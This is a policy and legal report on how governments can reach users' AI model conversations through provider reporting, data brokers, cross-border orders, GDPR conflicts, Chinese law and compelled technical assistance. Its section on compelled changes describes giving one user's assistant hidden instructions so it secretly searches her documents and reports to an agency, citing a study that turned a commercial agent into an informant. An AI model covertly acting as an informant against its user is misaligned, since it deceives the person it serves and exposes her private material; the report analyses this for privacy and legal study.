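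US law requires a company to report child abuse material that it becomes aware of, but OpenAI and Anthropic also search for it, which the law does not require. Anthropic checks uploads against known illegal images, which produced 12,614 of its reports, and uses a classifier to find new ones. The report counts overstate how many people are involved, since a company may file several reports about the same user.

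Providers can also disclose chats to prevent death or serious injury. OpenAI announced in August 2025 that, after human reviewers had looked at a conversation, it might tell police about a user who seemed to pose an imminent threat to others. It doesn't publish a separate count of such referrals.

A spy agency would learn little about a trade negotiation from reports like these. But they show that providers have the staff and software to search conversations for particular subjects and link those conversations to a named user. If a government wanted to search for other subjects, some of the necessary staff and software would already be in place, although current law doesn't let it simply tell a provider to do so.

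### Buying the data

An agency that can't get a warrant, or doesn't want to, can sometimes buy personal information. Apps and advertising companies sell location and browsing records to data brokers, who resell them to anyone willing to pay, including governments. US agencies have held that they don't need a warrant for data on sale to the public. Critics call this the data broker loophole.

The Stored Communications Act leaves a gap that can let the government buy records about users. A provider covered by the act generally can't sell the content of its users' communications or voluntarily give the government other records about those users. But it can give those other records to a private company, which may then sell them to the government. Many brokers and app makers aren't covered by the act.

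In 2024, the House passed a bill to stop agencies from buying such data, but the Senate never voted on it. The campaign for a ban has since become part of the debate over renewing Section 702. In Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026), Jason Pye of the Due Process Institute called it "incomprehensible" that Congress might renew the law without banning these purchases. *Chatrie* strengthens the critics' argument, because the court has now said that people keep a privacy interest in records held by a technology company. But the case was about police demanding data, and the government can reply that a willing seller isn't being compelled.

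Assistants give brokers more to collect. A 2026 measurement of 20 chatbots found that 17 shared information with third parties, though this doesn't mean that 17 companies sell their users' chats. Websites routinely send advertising and analytics firms details such as a device identifier or the address of the page. A page address may reveal little, but it can reveal more if it contains the conversation's title.

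The text of chats has also reached data brokers through software that runs between the user and the chatbot. In December 2025, the security company Koi reported that a popular VPN browser extension was copying its users' conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and that its owner shared the data with an affiliated data broker. An official who installed the extension would have exposed her ChatGPT questions even if OpenAI protected them carefully.

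There is no public evidence that an intelligence agency, American or foreign, has bought chatbot conversations. The closest documented case is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. According to reporting quoted by Restore the Fourth, the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow the collection and analysis of commercial bulk data on Americans, such as their locations and web browsing. The reported request shows an interest in using Claude to analyse bought data, but not in buying users' conversations with it.

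Buying chats from data brokers would suit a foreign intelligence service with no legal power over a US provider. A 2024 US law forbids brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to countries such as China and Russia, but it doesn't protect an EU trade official. A buyer would probably struggle to get one particular person's chats, because brokers sell whatever their sources collect. A service might more easily find someone in a ministry who had mentioned tariffs to a chatbot, if it didn't matter who.

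## Does it matter which country the provider and its servers are in?

A provider's nationality usually matters more than the location of its servers. Under the US stored communications law (18 U.S.C. § 2713), a provider must hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control" whether the data is in the United States or abroad. Even if the trade official's ministry paid to keep her chats in Frankfurt, a US court could order the American company that runs the servers there to produce them.

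### The emails in Dublin

Congress added that rule because of a dispute over one email account. In December 2013, a judge in New York issued a warrant for the account in a drug investigation. Microsoft handed over the account details it held in the United States but refused to fetch the emails from its data centre in Dublin, arguing that a US warrant had no force there. An appeals court agreed in 2016, and the government took the case to the Supreme Court.

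The court heard the case in February 2018 but never decided it. In March, Congress passed the CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act), which Microsoft supported. The Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act* explains that the law settled the question in the government's favour, so the court dismissed the case as moot on 17 April.

The CLOUD Act extended the reach of existing criminal orders, and investigators still need a warrant for content. A US intelligence agency that wanted the official's negotiating position would instead use FISA, which also reaches European servers, though Europeans often describe the CLOUD Act as a spying law. *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques* (Richard, 2025), a report for the French Senate, describes Section 702 of FISA as covering foreigners' data on servers that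 US cloud companies manage, including servers outside the United States.

*Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (2020) points out that Congress didn't define "possession, custody, or control". In other kinds of cases, some US courts have asked whether a company has a legal right to the data, and others have asked whether it could get the data in practice. The difference matters when a foreign subsidiary holds the data. A US parent company that runs its Irish subsidiary's systems would almost certainly have control under the practical test.

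OpenAI says that an Irish company serves its users who live in the European Economic Area, and that police from outside Ireland should normally request those users' data through diplomatic channels or legal assistance treaties. This is an obstacle for the Brazilian police, for example, but less of one for a US court, which can send its order to OpenAI's American company and ask whether that company can retrieve the data. OpenAI also keeps its search indexes of connected document stores in the United States by default.

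### How a provider can contest an order

A provider can ask a judge to cancel or narrow an order. The CLOUD Act gives the provider 14 days to object if the customer is neither American nor living in the United States and disclosure would risk breaking another country's law. This applies only if the other country has signed an agreement with the United States under the act. The EU began negotiating one in 2019 and, as far as is publicly known, still has none.

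A company trying to protect the trade official's data would have to rely on comity, an older principle under which judges weigh another country's laws against the American interest in getting the evidence. A judge can accept that disclosure would break EU law and still order it.

Companies sometimes win court challenges to government demands for data. In May 2026, representatives of Microsoft, Google and Amazon in France testified under oath to a parliamentary inquiry. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026) records Corine de Bilbao, president of Microsoft France, saying that Microsoft had won a case in a US federal court over a FISA order, though she gave no details. She also said that Microsoft systematically contests demands for its customers' data and that its contracts commit it to challenging them in court.

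### The agreements with Britain and Australia

The CLOUD Act also allows the US government to sign agreements that let each country's authorities send orders directly to the other's companies. Previously, foreign police had to ask the US government to get the evidence, and the US Department of Justice says a steep rise in such requests had strained its resources and slowed its responses. The agreement with the UK took effect in October 2022 and the one with Australia in January 2024.

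Both agreements cover only serious crime, which generally means offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years. Under the British agreement, British authorities can't target Americans or anyone in the United States, and US authorities can't target people in Britain. The Justice Department told Congress in 2024 that over two years Britain had sent about 20,000 requests, nearly all to intercept communications as they happened, and the United States had sent 63.

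The trade official is neither American nor in the United States, so a British order could reach her account at a US provider if she were suspected of taking bribes. It couldn't be used just to learn her views on tariffs, because those aren't a crime. The agreements also don't require companies to be able to decrypt data. Britain pursues that through separate notices to companies.

### What EU law forbids and what it allows

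Under Article 48 of the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, an order from a court or authority outside the EU to hand over personal data can be recognised or enforced in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance between police forces. A US warrant therefore isn't enough by itself, though a company may have another lawful ground for sending the data.

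A US provider with servers in Frankfurt could therefore be held in contempt in New York for refusing an order, or fined in Europe for obeying it. GDPR fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. De Bilbao told the inquiry that Microsoft's contracts promise to respect EU law without exception, and also that Microsoft must meet its obligations in each country where it operates. If a US court upheld an order that Article 48 prohibits, Microsoft couldn't do both. Article 48 gives Microsoft a good argument in the US court, but the judge could still reject it. If the order is secret, European regulators may never learn of the conflict.

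The EU has also made it easier for police in its member states to get data across borders. Under the e-Evidence Regulation, adopted in 2023 and applicable from 18 August 2026, a court or prosecutor in one member state can send an order directly to a provider's representative in another. The provider normally has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency. A judge must approve orders for content, which are mostly limited to crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years. Like the CLOUD Act, the regulation applies regardless of where the company stores the data.

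The regulation covers services that let users communicate with each other, and services that store or process data for users if storage is a defining part of what they offer. Copilot saves its chats in a mailbox, so it probably qualifies. It is less clear whether a standalone chatbot does, although one that keeps years of conversations and a memory of the user looks increasingly like a storage service. The regulation applies to criminal cases and gives no powers to intelligence services.

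### The agreements that judges keep striking down

EU law also restricts ordinary transfers, such as those made when a European company uses an American assistant. Personal data can flow freely to another country only if the European Commission decides that the country's protections are "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. The Commission has approved three arrangements with the United States since 2000. The EU's highest court annulled two of them, Safe Harbor in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020 (WilmerHale, *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*, 2025).

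Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, brought both cases, and US surveillance was central to each. In the second, *Schrems II*, the court objected that Europeans couldn't challenge Section 702 collection before an independent court. Uren (2026) notes in *Supreme Court Undermines Section 702* that an American intelligence officer would find this objection ridiculous, because intelligence agencies don't usually let their targets appeal.

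President Biden tried to meet the objection in 2022 with Executive Order 14086. It requires US signals intelligence to be necessary and proportionate, and it set up the Data Protection Review Court to hear Europeans' complaints. The court's rulings bind the intelligence agencies, but it can't tell complainants much because of secrecy. Uren found only one European complaint recorded for 2024. The order also bans collecting foreign companies' secrets to give American companies an advantage. That ban wouldn't protect the trade official's tariff position, which belongs to a government and would help the US government negotiate.

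The Commission relied on that order when it approved the third arrangement, the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, in 2023. Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul it, partly because US agencies can collect data in bulk without prior approval. The court rejected his case on 3 September 2025. According to FKKS's *EU General Court Upholds EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*, the court found that judicial review after collection is enough and that the review court provides it. EUR-Lex's *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe* (2025) is the official notice of his appeal to the Court of Justice, which had not ruled by 19 November 2026.

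Opponents of the framework gained another argument on 29 June 2026, when the US Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The FTC enforces the privacy promises that American companies make under the framework, and EU treaty law requires supervision to be independent. In *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, noyb, the group Schrems founded, counts 259 references to the FTC in the European Commission's decision and concludes that the whole framework has collapsed.

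That goes too far as an argument about spying, because the FTC polices companies and does not supervise the NSA. Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, quotes Commission official Louisa Klingvall making much the same point. The EU's data protection authorities were worried enough to ask the Commission for a review in July.

The weaknesses that bear on surveillance are in the review court and its oversight. The court is part of the executive branch and exists only by executive order, which any president can change. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which is supposed to oversee the court, has lacked a quorum since President Trump dismissed its three Democratic members in January 2025. Schrems was drafting a new challenge in August but had not filed it by 19 November.

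If the Court of Justice struck down the framework, the more than 3,700 participating companies and organisations would need another legal basis for their transfers, such as standard contracts. The ruling would bind companies and regulators in Europe, but not the NSA. It might still reduce what the NSA can collect, since Uren points out that Section 702 collection from Europe relies on these transfers. But if European customers responded by moving their data to an American company's servers in Frankfurt, US orders would still cover it.

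### What the lapse of Section 702 does to the European argument

Much of the European case against transferring data to the US has been about Section 702. The law has lapsed, but little has changed for Europeans so far because collection can continue until March 2027. The heads of the US intelligence community, the CIA and the Justice Department wrote to Congress in November asking it to restore the law, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*.

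If Congress doesn't renew the law, the switch to individual court orders would answer much of the objection in *Schrems II*, at least for people who don't work for a government. Latombe and Schrems would have a weaker case on compelled collection, though the order that set up the review court could still be withdrawn at any time.

The lapse could also put the framework at risk. The Commission approved the framework after examining US law as it stood in 2023, and King & Spalding's *Framework Intact for Now* stresses that the Commission must keep monitoring that law and can suspend, amend or repeal its decision if the law changes. If an executive order filled the gap, as two senators have suggested, Europeans would probably find it harder to accept than a statute, because any president could rewrite it.

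Renewing Section 702 with a warrant requirement for searches about Americans would leave the European objection exactly where it was.

### "No, I cannot guarantee"

On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to US authorities without French consent. Carniaux, who was under oath, replied, "No, I cannot guarantee" it, according to All About Industries' *Microsoft confirms US access to EU data even with local hosting*. heise online's *Not sovereign* explains that the question concerned data Microsoft holds through UGAP, which buys services for French public bodies such as schools and town halls.

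ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* adds that he said Microsoft provides the data if it is compelled to. PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access* reports that he also told the senators that Microsoft resists unfounded requests and that no European company had been affected in recent years. His answer revealed nothing new about US law, and any American cloud company would have had to give the same one, but it mattered because Microsoft had been selling European storage as a protection.

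In May 2026, Microsoft, Google and Amazon faced much the same question at the inquiry, chaired by Latombe, the politician trying to overturn the data framework. He and his colleague Cyrielle Chatelain repeatedly asked whether the companies would have to hand over French data once they had lost every appeal.

- De Bilbao said that Microsoft had never disclosed a European public body's data, and had disclosed a private company's data once in three years. She didn't say yes or no.
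- Amazon's representative said that it had never given the US government data belonging to a business or government outside the United States, even in response to secret requests.
- Google's representative said that it obeys judges in the countries where it operates. On FISA, he could offer only the broad ranges that US law allows.

Chatelain concluded that all three would comply. Latombe doubted that anyone could publish an exact count that included secret orders, and said that if the companies' figures were complete, the CLOUD Act and FISA would be useless. His doubt is reasonable for FISA orders, because an employee in Paris may not know about a secret order served in the United States. The testimony is better evidence about ordinary criminal requests, which companies can usually count. It suggests that these requests rarely reach European organisations' data.

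### What "sovereign cloud" changes

Cloud companies have responded with services they call "sovereign", though the arrangements differ considerably. Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in January 2026. It is separate from Amazon's other systems, and staff in the EU run it. Amazon still owns it, so a US court could ask whether the parent company controls the data. Amazon says it can't hand over customers' data because its hardware prevents its staff from reading it.

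Two French services go further by also changing who owns the service. Orange and Capgemini set up Bleu, which runs Microsoft's technology on systems physically disconnected from Microsoft's public cloud. Microsoft has no shares in Bleu and no operational control over it. S3NS, which the defence company Thales controls, does the same with Google's technology, and Google has an observer's seat without a vote. Microsoft or Google should therefore have no data to hand over under a US order, unless it can reach the data through software it maintains.

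The French cybersecurity agency certifies services that meet its strictest requirements, including protection from foreign laws, under a scheme called SecNumCloud. Google's representative acknowledged that an American-owned company can't qualify. French law has required state bodies to use protected hosting for particularly sensitive data since 2024, and in December 2025 a Senate committee backed extending the rule to larger local authorities from 2030. Certified services cost about 25% to 40% more than the same provider's uncertified ones, according to Richard.

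A cloud provider's certificate may not cover the assistant a ministry wants. S3NS was certified in December 2025 for basic computing and for platforms for building software, but not for ready-made software such as email and document suites. A ministry could run its own model there, but it couldn't assume that an American company's office assistant had the same protection.

Some public bodies are nevertheless switching to domestic providers. The Sénat's *L’urgence d’agir pour éviter la sortie de route*, the inquiry's 2025 summary, called it a clear error to put France's national health data platform on Microsoft's cloud. The platform has since chosen Scaleway, a French company, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu* of another hearing in 2026.

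### Why holding the key helps less with an assistant

De Bilbao told the inquiry that Microsoft can't supply readable data when the customer keeps the encryption keys in its own vault. This is a strong protection for stored files. If a US court orders Microsoft to produce a document and only the ministry holds the key, Microsoft can hand over only scrambled text.

An assistant can't work on encrypted text. When the official asks for a summary of the document, the ministry's vault has to decrypt it for the system that runs the model. The provider's computers then hold a readable copy for at least as long as it takes to produce the answer. The answer, the saved chat and anything the assistant adds to its memory are new data, so they also need to be encrypted with the ministry's key. Otherwise, the provider will hold a readable version of the document's main points.

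The ministry still gains the ability to log every request for the key, which might reveal unusual access, and to cut the provider off, which makes old files unreadable again. But a provider that can unlock a file to answer the official's question may also be able to unlock it in response to an order.

Microsoft offers a stricter option, Double Key Encryption, which prevents both Microsoft by itself and Copilot from reading a file. A ministry could encrypt its negotiating limits this way and use the assistant only for agendas and travel. Protected hardware is meant to avoid this choice by letting the model process data that the server's operator can't see.

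### China's duty to assist

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 imposes a broader duty than any in FISA. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep secret what they learn of it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request that help. The law doesn't limit the duty to communications companies or require a court's approval.

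Lawyers disagree about how far the law reaches. In 2018 the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, in an opinion that Huawei submitted to US regulators, argued that the law doesn't authorise agencies to make companies plant backdoors in their equipment and doesn't apply to Huawei's subsidiaries abroad. The firm could point to the words "in accordance with law" and to Article 8, which requires the agencies to respect people's rights. Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, replied that such limits mean little if no court will enforce them against the state, and that the important question is whether a Chinese company could actually refuse.

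Western summaries sometimes make the law look clearer than it is. Richard's report quotes the duty to help as applying "both inside and outside the country" (in French), but leaves out the words between the duty and that phrase. The phrase comes from Article 10, where it describes the agencies' own operations. Article 7, which contains the duty, doesn't say whether a Chinese company's European subsidiary must help.

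The argument over foreign subsidiaries hardly matters for an assistant whose data is in China. Article 35 of the Data Security Law of 2021 separately requires organisations to cooperate when the police or state security agencies need data for national security or a criminal investigation. Article 36, which is similar to the GDPR's Article 48, forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval.

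Clarke's argument is the more persuasive one when the company is based in China. Microsoft can sue the US government and sometimes wins. No Chinese AI company is known to have fought an intelligence request in court, and none publishes figures on how many it receives. But the contrast is smaller for the trade official than for an American, because Section 702 doesn't require a judge to consider her case individually either.

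### What regulators found about DeepSeek

DeepSeek, whose chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025, has said in its privacy policy that it stores users' data in China. South Korea's privacy regulator had the app withdrawn from Korean app stores that February while it investigated. In April, the regulator reported that DeepSeek had sent users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States without getting users' consent or disclosing the transfers in its privacy policy.

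The data included the text of users' prompts, which went to Volcano Engine, a cloud company owned by ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok. DeepSeek said it used Volcano Engine's services to improve security and the app's design. The regulator considered sending the prompts unnecessary and told DeepSeek to have them deleted. DeepSeek had stopped sending them on 10 April, and the app returned to Korean stores later that month.

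In January 2025, Italy's data protection regulator asked DeepSeek what data it collected, why, and whether it stored the data in China. The two companies behind the chatbot replied that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them. The regulator called the answer completely insufficient and ordered them to stop processing Italians' data.

Neither regulator investigated espionage or reported that Chinese intelligence had obtained anyone's chats. In June 2025, an unnamed US official told Reuters that DeepSeek was supporting China's military and intelligence operations and sharing user information with the country's surveillance system, but offered no public evidence. The Korean case shows that prompts went to a second Chinese company without users' knowledge, which gave Chinese authorities another company from which they could request them.

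Storing data outside China doesn't fully protect it if staff in China can open it. In May 2025, Ireland's data protection regulator fined TikTok €530 million, largely because employees in China could view European users' data remotely. TikTok had not shown that the data would be as well protected from Chinese security laws as EU standards require.

These concerns apply to DeepSeek's own service. DeepSeek also publishes its models for anyone to download. A ministry that runs one on its own computers, without a connection to DeepSeek, doesn't send the company any prompts.

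Other countries also have broad powers over providers. According to Richard's report, India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act requires companies to give the state data it needs for a legal function, security or public order. An Indian provider would raise many of the same questions as a Chinese one, although India's courts are much more independent.

### The trade official's four choices

Suppose the official's ministry is choosing between four assistants. The table lists the governments that could order the provider to hand over her chats.

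| Provider and servers | Orders that reach the data | Main limit on them |
|---|---|---|
| US provider, US servers | US police and intelligence agencies; British and Australian police for serious crime | A warrant for US police; no individual warrant under Section 702 |
| US provider, EU servers | All of the above, plus authorities in the country with the servers | The same, plus a conflict with GDPR Article 48 |
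| European provider, EU servers | The provider's home country; police elsewhere in the EU | National law; US orders too if the company has enough ties to the United States |
| Chinese provider, Chinese servers | Chinese police and intelligence agencies | Few that a company could enforce in practice |

If a US provider moves its servers to Europe, the US government can still demand data from it, and the government of the host country can too. The move gives the company a stronger argument against a US order and makes its conduct easier for European regulators to inspect. EU police can also approach US providers whose servers are in the US, through the companies' European representatives.

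A European provider takes the data out of reach of most US orders, but only if neither the provider nor its cloud host is subject to US jurisdiction. Inside Privacy (2019) explains that US authorities can serve an order on a European company's American subsidiary, which must produce any data it controls, including data its parent holds. A company without a subsidiary may still come under US jurisdiction if it does enough business there. If it rents its servers from an American cloud company, that company may hold the data as well. Latombe told the inquiry that Amazon, Microsoft and Google have 70% of the European cloud market.

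European governments also spy. If the ministry chose Mistral, a French AI company, the French intelligence services could seek her data under a law that permits surveillance to protect France's major foreign policy and economic interests, among other reasons. The prime minister authorises such surveillance after consulting an independent commission, normally without a judge. An official from another EU country might find that acceptable, but perhaps not if she is negotiating against France over the EU's common position.

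The right choice therefore depends on which country she is negotiating with. The United States can legally compel an American provider to hand over her notes, wherever the servers are. The same provider would keep them out of reach of Chinese orders if she were negotiating with China. A ministry that negotiates with many countries would do best to use a provider under its own country's law or run the assistant on its own hardware.

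### Hackers don't need jurisdiction

All of this applies only to orders to the provider. Hackers can use a forged token or stolen application credential over the internet from anywhere, so Chinese hackers can read a mailbox in Frankfurt as easily as one in Virginia. EchoLeak would have worked the same wherever the ministry's Copilot ran.

Unlike distance, separating systems can limit what a hacker reaches. A key stolen from Microsoft's public cloud presumably wouldn't open a mailbox at Bleu, because the two are disconnected. But Amazon's representative argued at the inquiry that big cloud companies detect attacks better because they see so many of them. Amazon has an obvious interest in saying so, but a ministry that moves to a small provider with few security staff could become easier to hack even as it protects itself from court orders.

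Moving data out of the United States can remove a legal protection. American agencies need a directive or a court order to get a foreigner's data from a company in the US. If the servers are abroad, the NSA can try to break into them under Executive Order 12333 without going to the surveillance court.

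## Can a provider be ordered to make the assistant report on its user?

Most of the orders described so far make a provider hand over records it already has. A government could also try to make the provider change the assistant so that it collects more about a particular user. There is no public record of a government ordering an AI company to do this. Britain and Australia have laws that let ministers order companies to build new ways of helping investigators, and those laws probably cover AI assistants. US law is less clear because the best-known disputes ended before a court settled the main point.

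### What an order could change

A fairly mild order would make the provider keep chats it would normally delete, as a US court ordered OpenAI to do in the New York Times's copyright case. An agency might want such an order for just one user, such as the trade official.

The provider could also send an agency a copy of each question and answer in real time. The agency would then see a concession that an official drafted and deleted five minutes later. The provider's servers hold readable text while the model works on it, so the provider wouldn't have to break any encryption.

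The most intrusive order would require a provider to give one user's assistant extra instructions. Providers already send the model standing instructions that users don't normally see, and they could add a line for a single account telling the assistant to report, for example, anything it finds about tariffs. *AI Snitches Get Glitches* (Jeong, Pham and colleagues, June 2026) showed that a few changes to a commercial agent's instructions were enough to turn it into an informant on its user.

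An assistant with such instructions could open documents the official never asked about, using the permission she gave it for her own work. Stored chats, by contrast, contain only what she and the assistant have already discussed. In a US criminal case, investigators would probably need a warrant covering her mailbox as well as her chats, because the assistant would be searching the mailbox for them.

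### A car that listened to its passengers

The nearest US precedent for a live tap on an assistant is a dispute over an in-car assistance system from the early 2000s. The system, fitted in some luxury cars, connected drivers to a call centre for directions or roadside help. If someone stole the car, the company running the system could open a phone line to it and listen without the people inside knowing. The FBI got a series of 30-day court orders requiring the company to help it bug suspects using this feature. The company obeyed the first order, resisted the next and eventually appealed.

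In November 2003, a federal appeals court ruled two to one for the company in *The Company v. United States*, but most of its reasoning favoured the FBI. Judge Marsha Berzon wrote that the wiretap law's duty to assist covers a business that serves the target and is "uniquely situated" to help with the interception (*In the Matter of the Application of the United States*, 2003). She also rejected the argument that a court couldn't make the company's staff take part.

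The company won because the law requires "a minimum of interference" with the customer's service, and the listening mode shut the service down. If the driver pressed the emergency button while only the FBI was on the line, nobody would respond. In *United States for an Order Authorizing the Roving Interception of Oral Communications*, Judge Richard Tallman agreed that the company had a duty to help but thought it could have carried out the order lawfully.

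An AI provider would find it hard to win on the same ground, because it serves the user, may be the only company able to copy her chats as they happen, and could copy them without interrupting the service. The ruling binds federal courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. Section 702 also requires companies to assist with "a minimum of interference", so a provider that received an intelligence directive might face a similar argument.

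The comparison is weaker for extra instructions. The car company already had the listening feature, and the FBI didn't ask it to write new software. The wiretap law deals with communications as they happen, which fits a live chat fairly well but not a search through last year's email. A provider could also argue that an assistant secretly working for someone else is no longer the service its user signed up for. The 2003 court had no reason to consider this argument, because a car's navigation system doesn't give advice or handle its owner's private papers.

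### Lavabit's keys

In June 2013, the FBI wanted to know who was corresponding with Edward Snowden, who had just leaked NSA documents. Snowden used Lavabit, a small encrypted email service in Texas. A court ordered Lavabit to help the FBI record information such as the addresses on Snowden's messages, but not their text. When Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, didn't comply, the government demanded the private encryption keys that protected traffic to and from the site.

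Those keys protected about 400,000 users. Levison offered to write software that would collect the one account's data and deliver it later, but prosecutors wanted the data in real time and didn't want to rely on him. He then gave them the keys as an 11-page printout in tiny type. The judge fined him $5,000 a day until he supplied a usable copy. Levison handed one over after two days and shut down the company.

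An appeals court upheld the contempt finding in 2014, mainly because Levison had failed to raise his best arguments in the lower court. The court didn't decide whether the government can generally demand a provider's keys, but the case shows that a company that can't or won't isolate one customer's data may face a demand that exposes every customer's data.

OpenAI or Anthropic could isolate one account much more easily than Lavabit could, so an agency would have less reason to ask for encryption keys. That makes a narrow order more practical and harder to refuse. Levison could protest by closing a business he largely ran himself, but a company with hundreds of millions of users couldn't realistically do that.

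### Apple and the San Bernardino iPhone

The FBI's dispute with Apple was over an order to write new software. After a couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, the FBI recovered one attacker's work iPhone. The phone could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. In February 2016, a magistrate judge ordered Apple to make a version of its operating system that would remove this protection and let the FBI try passcodes by computer.

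The judge relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue the orders they need to carry out their work. In 1977, the Supreme Court had used it to make a telephone company help record the numbers a suspect dialled. The Supreme Court considered how closely the company was connected to the matter, how much the order would burden the company, and whether the government needed its help.

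Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten people two to four weeks. It argued that this was too burdensome, that Congress had never authorised such orders, and that forcing it to write code violated its right to free speech. The FBI dropped the case in March after paying another company to get into the phone, so no higher court ruled on these arguments. A magistrate judge in Brooklyn had meanwhile refused to issue a similar order in a drug case, reasoning that the 1789 law couldn't give the government a power that Congress had considered but not granted.

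An AI provider would have a weaker argument than Apple did about the burden of complying, since adding a few instructions takes much less work than writing a new operating system. Its argument about Congress would be as good as Apple's, and its free-speech argument might be better, because the order would make its product deceive a customer in conversation. The facts of the Apple case were also unusually favourable to the FBI. It already had the phone, and the user's employer, which owned the phone, had agreed to the search. The user was dead, whereas the trade official would be alive and still using her assistant.

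### What Yahoo reportedly built

A less famous case comes closer to intelligence collection. Reuters reported in October 2016 that Yahoo had built software in 2015 to search all its customers' incoming email for a set of characters supplied by US intelligence officials. The New York Times then reported that the order came from the secret surveillance court and that Yahoo had adapted its existing filters for spam and child abuse images. Yahoo called the Reuters article misleading and said the scanning it described "does not exist on our systems", which left open whether it had existed earlier.

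If the reports are right, US intelligence has already made one provider, Yahoo, change its software to look for new material. This is a concern for AI companies, which also run software that searches for abuse. But Yahoo's program looked for fixed text, which is quite different from asking an assistant to judge which of a person's documents matter. The government has never published the order, so outsiders can't check how the court justified it.

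### Britain's technical capability notices

British law addresses this more directly. Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the home secretary can give a company a technical capability notice, which requires it to maintain the ability to help when investigators bring a warrant. A notice can require the company to remove encryption it has applied, and can cover companies abroad. The home secretary must first consult the company, consider the cost and technical difficulty, and get approval from a Judicial Commissioner, a senior judge who reviews surveillance decisions.

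*The Ticker Tape* (Keenan and Basri, 2026) explains that a notice doesn't authorise surveillance by itself. Investigators still need a warrant or similar authorisation to use what the company has built. In the trade official's case, British agencies could seek an interception warrant to protect the country's economic well-being if the talks were also relevant to national security.

The government's *Notices regime code of practice* (2025) applies these powers to services that help people create, manage or store communications, including web email and cloud services. An assistant that drafts and stores emails seems to be such a service, so a notice could plausibly require its provider to build a system for copying one user's chats to investigators.

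It is less clear whether a notice could require the company to give her assistant extra instructions. The company's obligations must come from a list approved by Parliament, which covers help with intercepting communications, obtaining communications data and interfering with equipment (hacking). Having an assistant search connected accounts might count as hacking. Under the act, the government can take a company abroad to court over a notice that relates to interception, but not over one that relates only to hacking warrants.

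Since the law changed in 2024, ministers can also require a company to tell them before making product changes that would reduce its ability to help. An AI company under such a notice might have to warn the Home Office before introducing chats that the company couldn't read. CCIA (2025), a trade association for technology companies, objected that the category of "new functionality" was so broad that the rule didn't fit the way companies develop products.

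### The dispute over Apple's backups

Apple is the only company publicly confirmed to have received one of these notices. It normally holds the encryption keys to the backups, photos and files that people store in iCloud. A setting called Advanced Data Protection puts the keys for most of this data on users' devices instead, so Apple can't read it even if served with a warrant. In January 2025, the Home Office ordered Apple to ensure it could provide access anyway.

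The Washington Post revealed the order on 7 February. Apple stopped offering the setting to new British users on 24 February, according to FIPR's *explainer of the issues posed by the Home Office Technical Capability Notice* (2025). Apple also challenged the order at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, and two campaign groups, Liberty and Privacy International, brought their own case. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* reports that a court filing later described an order covering iCloud customers anywhere in the world. The parties had agreed to assume the facts in the filing for the sake of argument, so it wasn't an official admission.

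The order angered the Trump administration. In August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop it. In October, the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued another order in September. That order covered only British users, according to Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers*. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first case because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second case in July 2026.

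On 19 November 2026, the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. The home secretary had argued that admitting this would damage national security. The judges inferred that officials had authorised earlier briefings to newspapers, and concluded that hostile groups would learn little from the confirmation. They haven't published the notice's contents or decided whether it is lawful. The three judges expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027 (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026).

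Apple argues that the act doesn't let ministers regulate the privacy features a company offers, and that the notice interferes with people's rights more than its aim requires. New users in Britain still couldn't turn the setting on as of 21 November, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (anoni.net community, 2026), though people elsewhere could. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) suggests that Apple effectively complied by withdrawing the setting.

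The dispute matters most for assistants such as Confer, whose providers can't read the conversations, because a notice might force the company to change the design or leave Britain. An ordinary assistant's provider can already read the chats, much as Apple holds the keys to iCloud email even when the setting is on. The provider could comply without withdrawing a popular feature, so users wouldn't have that warning.

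### Australia's ban on "systemic weakness"

Australia's Assistance and Access Act 2018 gives agencies three ways to get technical help:

- They can ask a company to help voluntarily.
- They can order it to use an ability it already has.
- The attorney-general, with the communications minister's approval, can order it to build a new one.

Agencies still need a warrant for surveillance that would otherwise require one. No order can make a company build a "systemic weakness" into its products or stop it from fixing one. The act defines a systemic weakness as one that affects a whole class of technology. The definition excludes a weakness that the company introduces selectively into technology connected with a particular person, unless this would put other people's information at risk.

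The ban would probably stop Australia from ordering an AI company to weaken the encryption on everyone's chats. It might not stop an order to add instructions to one suspect's assistant, because that would affect only one account and use a mechanism the company already has. The company could argue that any tool for secretly changing one account puts every account at risk, because a hacker or dishonest employee might use it. The outcome would depend on how well the company could control access to the tool.

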